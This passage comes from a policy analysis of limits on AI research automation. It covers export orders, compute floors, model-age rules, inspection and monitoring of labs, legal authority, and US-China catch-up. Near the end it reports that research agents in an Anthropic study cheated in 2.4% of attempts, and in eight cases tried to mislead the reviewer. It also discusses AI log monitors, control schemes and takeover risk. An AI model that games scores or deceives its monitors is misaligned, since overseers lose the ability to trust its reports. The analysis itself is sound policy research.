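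A permanent order could have done much more harm. If the government had also barred foreign nationals from every later model, Anthropic's foreign researchers would after a year be using tools about 15 ECI points behind the best. Cunningham and colleagues derived from staff reports a productivity gain of 9% per point. At that rate, the foreign researchers would get little more than a quarter as much done as colleagues with the newest models. Staff reports probably exaggerate the benefit of AI, but even half the effect per point would leave the foreign researchers about half as productive as their colleagues. That would give the lab a strong reason to move them to other work, and give them a strong reason to leave.

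The government could also find it easier to keep an order like this in place next time. In June, Anthropic had to shut out its American customers, who must have added to the pressure for a quick settlement. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. With such checks, a supplier could cut off only the people an order named, and the government could face fewer domestic complaints.

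The Center for AI Safety points out that a government willing to block a model over hacking could also forbid labs from fully automating AI research. The order shows that the Commerce Department can make a lab withdraw a model within hours. But an export order controls who gets access to a technology. A general limit on automated research would have to stop American researchers from using a model in an American office, and an export order would be an awkward way to do that.

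### OpenAI and Cursor

A customer can also become a competitor when a rival buys it. Cursor is a popular coding tool that lets programmers use models from several AI companies. On June 16, 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, exercised an option to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models, and proposed November 12 as the date.

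This process was much slower than the one in June. OpenAI gave about eleven weeks' notice, and by the proposed date almost five months would have passed since SpaceX took up its option. A long notice period is fairer to Cursor's customers, who have nothing to do with xAI's research. It also gives a competitor plenty of time to finish work that depends on the supplier's models.

Losing OpenAI's models inside Cursor shouldn't slow xAI much, because xAI has its own models and can build Cursor's software around them. The cutoff may matter more for distillation. A coding tool handles huge numbers of requests and answers, along with evidence of which answers programmers accepted. That could be valuable training data for a competitor, if the contracts allowed its use or the competitor ignored them. Ending access stops the supply of new answers but doesn't affect the data Cursor already has.

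### How much a frontier lab would lose

A lab with its own models can fall back on them, so it loses only the gap between them and the models it can no longer buy. If the supplier is three months ahead, that gap is a little under four ECI points at the current pace. By the same rough method as for the nine-month rule, losing the better model would slow the lab's progress by about 11%. After a year, the lab would be a little over a month behind where it would otherwise have been.

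That is close to an upper limit for a lab in this position. It assumes that the lab's researchers used the competitor's model for all their work and that the competitor cut them off completely. Fable's classifier covers only some types of work, and Anthropic said it would leave the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work alone. METR's interviews suggest that much of the gain from AI comes from everyday help to researchers, and a good deal of that would look like ordinary programming. Engineers could also split a sensitive project into pieces that each look harmless.

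Even flagged requests got a good answer in June, because the fallback was Opus 4.8, one of the best publicly available models until Fable 5 came out. Anthropic planned to keep using its latest Opus model as the fallback, so the restriction worked a bit like a rule limiting outsiders to older models. They could still get AI help with frontier development, but from a somewhat less advanced model.

Developers without a strong model of their own have more to lose. A start-up or a university group might have no substitute as good as Fable except another company's closed model, which they could switch to if that company didn't have a similar restriction. Chinese labs can fall back on open-weight models, including their own. Help with chips may be harder for them to replace. DeepSeek gave up on training a model with Huawei's chips in 2025, and Anthropic didn't want Claude to provide better software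 for those chips.

Restrictions on distillation could matter more than restrictions on advice for labs trying to catch up. Anthropic refuses requests for Claude to write out its internal reasoning, and recommends no fallback model for those requests. Lambert suspects that this reasoning is especially useful for training other models. He also suspects that suppliers can't fully prevent people from extracting it without making their models less intelligent, so a complete block would also hurt customers.

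None of these measures slows the leading lab, which keeps using its own best model. If every frontier lab withheld research help from the others, the labs behind would fall slightly further back, but the frontier would advance at almost the same pace. An extra month's lead would slow progress only if the leader chose to use it to slow down.

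## Defining, inspecting and enforcing a limit

To slow the leading lab as well as its rivals, a government would have to restrict research inside that lab. It would need the legal power to send in inspectors, and the inspectors would need to be able to recognise AI research.

### What counts as AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research as all the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems, including safety and security work. The definition covers tasks from choosing ideas to analysing results, including chores such as debugging code and building datasets.

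The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI is narrower. It covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, but not work on a single application, such as medical diagnosis. The table shows how a broad rule like the first definition and a narrower one like the treaty's would apply to five ordinary tasks at a lab.

| Task | Does a rule on all AI research apply? | Does a rule on capabilities research apply? |
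|---|---|---|
| Debugging a training pipeline | Yes | Yes, if the pipeline trains more capable general models |
| Speeding up inference | Yes | Probably, because better inference algorithms can make models more capable |
| Building an evaluation | Yes | Not unless the lab also trains on it |
| Interpretability work | Yes | Not unless the lab uses the findings to improve its models |
| General coding | Only if the code supports AI research | Only if the code supports capabilities research |

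The narrower rule would often allow or forbid the same work depending only on its purpose. A lab that makes inference twice as fast can serve twice as many customers, or run twice as many research agents on the same chips. A test of whether a model reports its results honestly needs tasks and a way to score them, and so does a reinforcement learning environment, so the lab can train on what its safety team built. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, might discover why it makes a certain kind of mistake, and their colleagues could then train the next model not to make it.

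OpenAI's repair of its long-task model is an example of this overlap. The company trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, a safety measure that probably also made it better at long research projects.

General coding is hard to limit mainly because there is so much of it. An engineer who asks an agent to fix the program that assigns jobs to chips may be helping customers, safety researchers and training runs at once.

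The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, with some practice, to tell when a model is helping with AI research. It expects separating safety research from capabilities research to be much harder, so it would require labs to publish their safety work. Alternatively, auditors could check that the reserved compute went to safety research and estimate how much the lab would gain by using the findings in its frontier models. The government could then adjust the compute floor accordingly. Auditors would then have to separate safety from capabilities themselves, so they would probably need to understand the research about as well as the people doing it.

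Inspectors can check compliance more easily if a rule doesn't depend on the purpose of research. Under a rule that sets a minimum level of compute for external inference, they mainly have to recognise outside customers. Under a model-age rule with no exceptions, they have to recognise AI research but don't have to determine its purpose.

### Ways to inspect a lab

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Does it exist today? |
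|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside the lab | What staff and AI agents are working on | Work that staff hide from them | In voluntary and limited forms |
| Compute records | How much compute each activity uses | The purpose of a job, or a false label | Yes, but labs use their own categories |
| Logs of AI activity | What each agent did | Work by people, or on another company's models | Yes, at some labs |
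| Whistleblowers | Deliberate cheating | Secrets that very few people know | Yes, though legal protection varies |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Which program a chip ran | Why it ran, and any undeclared chips | In early forms |
| Network monitoring | Whether chips are training a model or running one | What a running model is working on | Not yet as a proven inspection tool |

Auditors with the access of a senior employee would be best able to judge purpose, because they could ask people what they were doing and compare the answers with the code. Governments already keep inspectors on private premises in other industries. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site.

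METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a step in this direction, although its staff didn't have unrestricted access. Several labs have also given METR information for its Frontier Risk Report, but that involved answering questions and running tests, which is much less than letting someone work inside the company.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. After Amodei's November essay, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the labs still hadn't provided all the employee-like access they had promised. Both commitments are voluntary, and an evaluator who can stay only as long as the lab agrees is in a weak position to report a violation. A binding limit would need auditors with a legal right to be there. The AI Futures Project suggests choosing them and negotiating their access in advance, so they could start as soon as a rule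 took effect.

Compute records should be the easiest evidence to collect. Labs already track their compute closely because a big training run takes months of planning and needs reserved hardware. Chan and colleagues propose that labs report how much compute goes to each stage of training, to experiments, to evaluation, to internal AI agents and to customers. Most of the remaining work is sorting jobs into consistent categories, and Chan and colleagues think AI classifiers could help with this.

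An auditor could check a compute floor by sampling chip-hours at random. If 700 of 1,000 sampled chip-hours went to outside customers, the true share is very likely within about three percentage points of 70%. Random sampling is much worse at catching rare violations. If one agent session in 10,000 broke a model-age rule, a sample of 1,000 sessions would have less than a 10% chance of including a violation.

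To enforce a model-age rule, auditors would therefore probably need AI systems to read all the logs. Few employees would accept having everything they do monitored, but labs can monitor agents this way, and OpenAI already has a monitor that reviews whole sessions. The lab's secrets are also safer with an AI auditor than with a human, because inspectors can delete the AI's memory once it has reported any violations.

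Such an auditor would make mistakes, as Anthropic's classifier for Fable did, but it could look at the surrounding project before deciding. It would still miss an engineer who worked by hand or used another company's model from a private account.

Whistleblowers are most useful against large-scale cheating. Moving a big share of a lab's chips to forbidden research would involve many people, and only one of them would have to report it. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify a compute floor, if the penalties for cheating were harsh. The MIRI treaty would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

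Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust people at the lab. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can produce signed evidence of which program it is running. The AI Futures Project thinks labs would struggle to fake this evidence without physically tampering with their machines.

Governments are more capable opponents. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop if a state might secretly try to defeat them. Less secure versions might take only months.

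Network monitoring relies on a physical difference between training and inference. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could measure the traffic or limit the connections. But a research agent and a customer's chatbot both use inference, and their traffic could look much the same. Inspectors could tell them apart by reading the contents of the traffic, but customers would lose some privacy.

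### Measuring research automation

Inspectors also need some idea of what is normal at a lab. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated research and whether people can still oversee it. One is how researchers spend their time, as recorded by software. A shift from writing code to checking code written by AI would be good evidence of automation. Another is a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval, such as starting a training run or changing a product's code.

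No single measure is reliable. A lab's permission list might require human approval, but people could give it without reading what they were approving. Compute's share of the research budget could rise because AI was replacing staff, or because the lab had paid for a bigger training run. Chan and colleagues would therefore combine the measures. For example, it would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

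Labs would collect most of this data themselves, and might understate automation if they feared that the government would intervene. The measures could also change too late. If people did only one essential part of the research, such as choosing its direction, automating that part could greatly speed up the research while barely changing the figures. This is a serious weakness in any plan, like IFP's, to impose limits only after there is evidence of danger.

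Publishing detailed figures would reveal a lot to competitors, and many frontier labs stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. These totals would help a government follow the trend, but it would need each lab's figures to enforce a limit.

### Why a research ban is harder to verify

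A large training run is fairly easy to find because it needs thousands of expensive chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-class chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find ones with about 10,000. Groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Some of the research that Scher and colleagues want to stop might involve only a few people and ordinary computers.

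Their treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- much better methods for training general-purpose AI
- training methods designed to avoid the treaty's monitoring or compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision, and could move the boundary as the technology changed.

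Inspectors would track people under the treaty, since they can't observe ideas directly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, check where they now worked, and put auditors in the organisations most likely to break the ban. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so an unknown researcher with a good idea could easily escape attention.

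The treaty also allows inspections of suspicious sites, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In that time it could easily delete code, but it would have trouble removing thousands of chips from a building under surveillance. Every member of the treaty's Executive Council would also have to agree to an inspection. The United States and China would be the first members, so either could block an inspection of itself, though each could still use its own intelligence agencies to monitor the other.

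AI agents make a research ban even harder to check. Scher and colleagues warned that if models improved, inspectors might be unable to confirm that chips were doing only permitted work. This is already a practical problem at Anthropic.

If the research ban failed, the limits on training would also become harder to enforce. Suppose secret research tripled training efficiency each year. After two years, two H100s could do roughly what 16 do now, and 16 is the most the treaty allows outside monitored sites.

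The training limits would in turn support the ban, because a secret group couldn't easily test its ideas at scale. The ban would probably stop large, organised research programmes more reliably than small groups working on unusual methods.

### Legal authority in the United States

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers two kinds of federal restriction: a licensing system for developing and releasing models, and a secrecy system for AI research like the one for nuclear weapons. It concludes that no agency has the power to impose either, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

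Mark and Scher's main reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from requiring a shift away from coal power. In 2024, the court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Mark and Scher don't discuss compute floors or model-age rules, but such rules would change how some very large companies use their most valuable assets, so the doctrine would probably apply.

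The AI Futures Project is more optimistic than Mark and Scher about what the government could do now, although it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress's approval. Mark and Scher make the stronger legal case. They support restrictions on dangerous AI, and Scher helped draft the MIRI treaty, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

The Defense Production Act gives the president some power over industry for national defence. President Biden used it for an order on AI that Trump later revoked. The act lets the government collect information and require companies to fill its orders before private ones. Mark and Scher think that, on a generous reading, the act might even let the government tell cloud companies to refuse customers it hadn't vetted. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies the country needs, and a court might well reject its use to hold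 a technology back. Export controls, like June's order to Anthropic, are poorly suited to restricting research by Americans in the United States.

Even with a new law, an agency might be too slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or 180 if the rule is complex, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. For a complex rule, these steps could take 360 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer comments. At the current pace, the best models would gain about 15 ECI points in that time. Getting approval to send the labs a standard questionnaire could alone take more than 200 days.

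Agencies can skip public comment if they have good cause, but courts interpret that exception narrowly. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to write faster procedures into the law. The agency would still have to justify its choices, because courts can strike down rules that are "arbitrary and capricious." For instance, it would need evidence to choose a waiting period of nine months instead of six.

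Rules about research also raise a free speech problem. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged licensing requirements that kept him from freely publishing an encryption program, and a federal court accepted that his software was speech. The Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's parameters, which only give instructions to a machine.

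A ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech in advance. Courts nearly always reject these unless publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material.

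The MIRI treaty would forbid publishing or teaching banned research, and Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by restricting publication and funding. In the United States, the government's legal case would be weakest for a ban on publication. The Hugging Face breach did real harm, but far less than a hydrogen bomb could do.

Limits on compute should be easier to defend, since Mark and Scher say hardware falls outside the First Amendment. Courts have also upheld rules aimed at what software does, including restrictions on files for making guns. A requirement to publish safety research might face the opposite objection, that it forces companies to speak.

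Mark and Scher see less risk from the constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection. Courts normally accept economic regulation if it has a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and a licensing system is very unlikely to raise equal protection problems. But the law should state what a lab is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A lab that had already spent billions of dollars training a model would have more reason to demand a hearing than one that hadn't started.

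### The political position in late 2026

The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed on September 29 never to "stifle" AI, a few days after saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A law limiting research would therefore require him to change his mind or Congress to override his veto.

On the same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of these measures limits how much research a lab may do or which models it may use to do it. The auditors could still gain experience that a later law would need, if the companies let them see enough. In early October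 Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

The United States has also started to talk to China about AI. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US government announced on September 25 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned to hold their next exchange by November.

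That is a much smaller step than letting each other's inspectors into data centres. But Scher and colleagues never expected governments to adopt their whole treaty at once. They propose starting with transparency and other steps to build trust, which could include an incident channel. Agreeing on inspectors would be much harder. The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to take longer to choose auditors together than the United States would alone.

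## Side effects on rivals, safety research and competition

Until the United States and China agree on inspectors, a limit on research would apply only to American labs, and Chinese labs could use the time to catch up. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026).

### How quickly rivals would catch up

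The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, which fits the measured gaps between the two countries' models. But it estimates that Chinese labs would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American labs discovered. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would have less and less to copy and would have to do more of the work themselves.

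Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this argument into a formula. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower's own research advances at a speed a, and that copying closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month. The follower therefore moves at a + δG, and slows down as the gap shrinks. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after T months:

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

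If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, the leader's head start was G/(a + δG) months. So if a six-month lead takes 12 months to close, about 80% of the follower's progress came from copying. If the lead that takes 12 months to close is four months, the share is 94%, and if it is eight months, the share is 58%.

These shares are high, and nobody has measured the actual share. Gan calculates them from the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate, so they aren't independent evidence for it. If Chinese labs kept pace entirely through their own research, a six-month lead would last six months. If they also had as much compute as the American labs, the lead would last 4.4 months in Gan's model.

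At least in Gan's scenario, American labs could slow down a great deal without losing the lead. The follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Because research speed falls by less than compute does, the leader could cut the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 50% to just under 1% and stay ahead. The 5% that the proposed compute floors allow would be enough. But the lead would still shrink, and the United States would have less time to spare if it needed to stop later.

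The AI Futures Project also argues that racing might not protect the lead. American companies can't yet secure their models against a determined government, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American lab built one. If labs slowed capabilities research and hurried to improve security, the United States might have a larger lead when it mattered most. The larger lead depends on labs using the time for security, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did during their pauses in 2026.

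In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the time China needs to catch up. Halving the growth of China's research capacity, a rough stand-in for tighter chip controls, adds only 1.3 months. Gan doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of either, but the comparison supports the emphasis on theft and distillation.

The best time to slow down may also depend on whether China does the same. The AI Futures Project would like most of the extra time to come when models are very capable. Gan simulated a case where the leading country slowed down at that stage while its rival kept racing. If the leader continued at full speed, the probability of a catastrophe in either country was 80%. A limit on monthly risk raised it to 97%, and a model-age rule raised it to 87%. Using 5% of compute for capabilities and 25% for safety lowered it to 41%.

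The risk limit and the model-age rule slow the leader most near the end, so the follower can catch up when both countries have very capable models and each adds its own danger. The compute floors spread the delay more evenly, and most of their advantage comes from the extra safety research.

The percentages deserve little weight because they start from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed, and because Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader and never slows down. But the reversal is a serious problem for a model-age rule that applies only in the United States. When the calculation left out the rival, the same rule lowered the risk from 75% to 68%.

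The AI Futures Project replies that China might copy American rules because it also wants AI to be safe, and that if China didn't, American labs could speed up again before losing the lead. Speeding up again isn't a very reassuring option, because the labs would then be racing with more dangerous models than they have now.

### Compute and ideas that build up

Labs can also make up lost progress quickly after a restriction ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains that AI improves through better algorithms and better hardware, and that a pause in AI development wouldn't slow hardware at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use all the computing power that had become available during it, so progress that would have been gradual might come in one jump.

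The size of this compute overhang depends partly on whether a lab that resumed large training runs would only return to its old rate of progress or would catch up to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises this question.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an intermediate case. Compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. At full speed, a lab needs 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts, as in the AI Futures Project's example. A lab that pauses for the first 12 months has four times as much compute when it resumes. By Gan's formula, it then needs only about 11 months to make the same progress, so a one-year pause delays AI that beats top experts by about five months.

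Whether faster progress is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's scenario, the early pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab waits while its model is fairly safe and later spends less time with dangerous ones. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk because the lab then waits with a dangerous model.

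But Gan assumes that making a given improvement is equally dangerous at any speed. If people need time to test each new model and fix its problems, going faster makes each step riskier, and even the early pause could do harm. It seems more realistic to assume that speed adds risk, since OpenAI needed several weeks to fix the problems it found in its long-task model.

Ideas, like chips, can accumulate under a compute cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many past innovations would have been possible under various caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps at 1% to 10% of the compute used to train frontier models in 2025 might slow it somewhat. The count gives every innovation equal weight, but Josephson's evidence suggests that the most valuable ones need the most compute. Labs under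 a cap might therefore collect many promising ideas from small experiments and test them at full scale once the cap is lifted.

History gives some reason to doubt that a jump would follow. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none. But it is hard to think of another technology whose main input would keep doubling every six months during a ban.

The problem gets much worse in a long agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a deal in which the United States and China hold back software progress from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much AI compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway acceleration about five times as fast.

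If the deal collapsed in 2033, an acceleration that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the acceleration would take less than a day. Under Gan's assumption about compute and research speed, the speedup in 2040 would be smaller, at 100-fold, and the acceleration would take about four days, which would still leave governments little time to react.

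Under Plan A, companies would also publish their new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once. More countries and companies would have enough chips to try it, too.

Forethought points out that how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Someone who thinks a runaway acceleration is coming anyway and will almost certainly kill everyone has little to lose if it happens faster. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the acceleration, the deal could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

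Even before a deal collapses, growing compute makes cheating more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly resumes research at the start of a joint pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it starts cheating one year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

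Better monitoring helps, but there is a limit to what each country will pay for it. In Gan's main example, the deal stops being worth the cost of monitoring after almost 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would last until about month 32. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to the deal. Gan chose the values behind these figures for illustration, so they aren't forecasts.

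### Ways to prevent a jump

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A's answer to a breakdown of the deal, which is to destroy the compute built since the deal began. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. If one country caught the other cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

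Forethought doubts this would work. Finding the violation might take days, and by then the acceleration could be over. The cheating country could also copy its models and algorithms to a safe place before losing its chips.

The biggest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear war would here deter countries from enforcing the deal. The enforcing country would also have to destroy chip factories and a large part of the robot workforce, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attacks without human approval, but this would require a lot of trust in AI, and the two countries would have signed the treaty because they lacked that trust.

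Forethought would prefer to start by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. There would then be no stockpile to release, and governments could add chips later, which is much easier than destroying them. One drawback is that progress through bigger models may be safer, because large models can be powerful while still reasoning in text that people can read. A secret project could also get hold of leaked software more easily than a data centre full of chips.

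A deal that made all algorithms public would also help China. Forethought expects China to reach the algorithmic frontier under Plan A and nearly catch up on compute, so it would be better placed to win a race if the deal failed. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of AI takeover by much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese dominance.

According to the AI Futures Project, the stockpile matters less for limits inside one country because those limits wouldn't last as long. There would still be a stockpile, though. Under a compute floor, chips that had been serving customers could go back to research as soon as the rule ended. Under a nine-month model-age rule, the lab would already have newer models, so its research tools would improve by about 11 ECI points as soon as the rule ended. A government could make both changes less sudden by gradually raising the research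 share or shortening the waiting period.

### What safety researchers would lose

A rule against using AI in research could also slow work meant to make AI safer. An Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gives some idea of the loss. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, invented facts and telling users what they want to hear.

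Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, picked a training method and described it in a short paper. A monitor then checked the code. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and code, so they could build on each other's work.

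The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour a method had closed. It combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if any one of them did not improve. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, train on the benchmarks or make the model significantly worse at general tasks.

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. Their methods also worked on unseen benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

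Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average they overtook it after 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The study is better evidence that trial and error has become cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five of them could work for 48 hours for $960, not counting the chips for training. The human researchers received $150 an hour, so the same amount would pay for about six hours of one person's time.

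Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. For this kind of work, people seem to contribute most by deciding what to measure. A blanket ban on AI tools would leave researchers to do all the trial and error as well.

It is much less clear how much a ban would hinder work on harder problems. All ten failures already had good benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. An agent can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has noticed or that appears only after days of independent work, and such failures are among those that worry people most about advanced AI.

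A ban on tools might therefore slow safety research and capabilities research by different amounts. This matters because the effect of restrictions in Gan's model depends on how much safety research achieves. If it achieves nothing, compute floors raise the leading lab's probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and a model-age rule raises it by 16.8, because the lab spends more months running dangerous models and learns nothing from the extra time. In ten versions of the model where safety research does work, the floors lower the probability by 15 to 71 points. The model-age rule's effect ranges from a 12-point increase to a 36-point reduction.

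### Exemptions for safety work

A model-age rule would leave safety researchers with older tools, which might be good enough for some safety research. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap between the early version's behaviour and perfect behaviour. The released version, with all of its safety training, closed 72%.

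This is encouraging for the rule, but the two models were only two ECI points apart, far less than the gap a nine-month wait would create. Nobody has shown that a much weaker model could do the same job, especially if the newer model could hide its failures.

An exemption would let safety teams keep the best tools, but other teams could exploit it. Anthropic has published the code for running the agents. A lab could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics and use the same system to search for ways to make a model more capable. An inspector couldn't tell safety work from capabilities work by looking only at the agents or the chips they used.

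The inspector could still check what the agents were trying to improve. Every method in the study came with a description written before anyone saw the result, and each approval applied to one exact version of the code. Regulators could exempt projects that named their benchmarks in advance and kept similar records. The exemption would cover much of the routine work to correct known failures, but not open-ended safety research, where nobody knows in advance what to measure.

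The agents would also need monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a step that broke the rules. A safety exemption that relied on agents' own descriptions of their work would be open to the same deception.

For research that doesn't fit such a narrow exemption, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a reserved and published safety share is probably the better choice. Some capabilities work would get past the restrictions, but a total ban could do more harm if it stopped safety researchers from keeping up with the models labs were still building.

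### Who gains power

A lab that restricts outsiders but not itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, gains, mostly at the expense of developers with no strong model of their own. The US government's order in June gave other countries a reason to invest in models that nobody in America could switch off.

Fist and Khan worry about the head start that labs get from using new models before the public does. If progress sped up, a lead of a few months could mean a huge difference in ability, and one company might gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion, or become very rich. They admit the danger is speculative for AI. For comparison, they cite the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala.

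A government limit on every frontier lab would avoid giving one company this kind of private advantage, but it can still affect labs unequally. If every lab may use 5% of its compute for capabilities research, a lab with twice as many chips can do twice as much. Each lab must also find enough customers to meet the floor, which is easier for a company with millions of paying users than for a new one with good researchers and no product. Developers too small for the rule to cover could catch up until they grew large enough to be covered too.

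The distribution of power is hardest to predict when assessors decide how fast each lab may go. A hostile government could abuse the limit on risk that the AI Futures Project prefers. Corruption would also be harder to prove than under a compute floor, where the only question is whether a lab used its chips as required.

To make the estimates less arbitrary, the group would average those of several assessors and give each assessor the same weight at every company. One biased assessor could still stop a company. If three equally weighted assessors put a lab's monthly risk at 0.5%, 0.8% and 2%, the average is 1.1%, which breaks a 1% limit even though two of the three estimates are below it. A median would be harder to manipulate, but it might ignore the only assessor who had noticed a real danger.

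### The charge of self-interest

Many critics think the leading labs want a slowdown because it would protect their position. An EconoTimes article, first published in The Conversation, argues that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A voluntary slowdown might also head off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. The labs have also spent enormous sums on their existing models and would benefit from time to earn the money back.

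The article also suggests that a safety pause would be a convenient excuse if AI progress were levelling off. That suggestion looks weak now, given the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic less than two months later.

The labs respond that they can't slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals. Nolan reports that they want neutral, government-backed rules for every company at once. Competition is a good reason to want common rules, but it doesn't address the complaint that some of them favour big companies.

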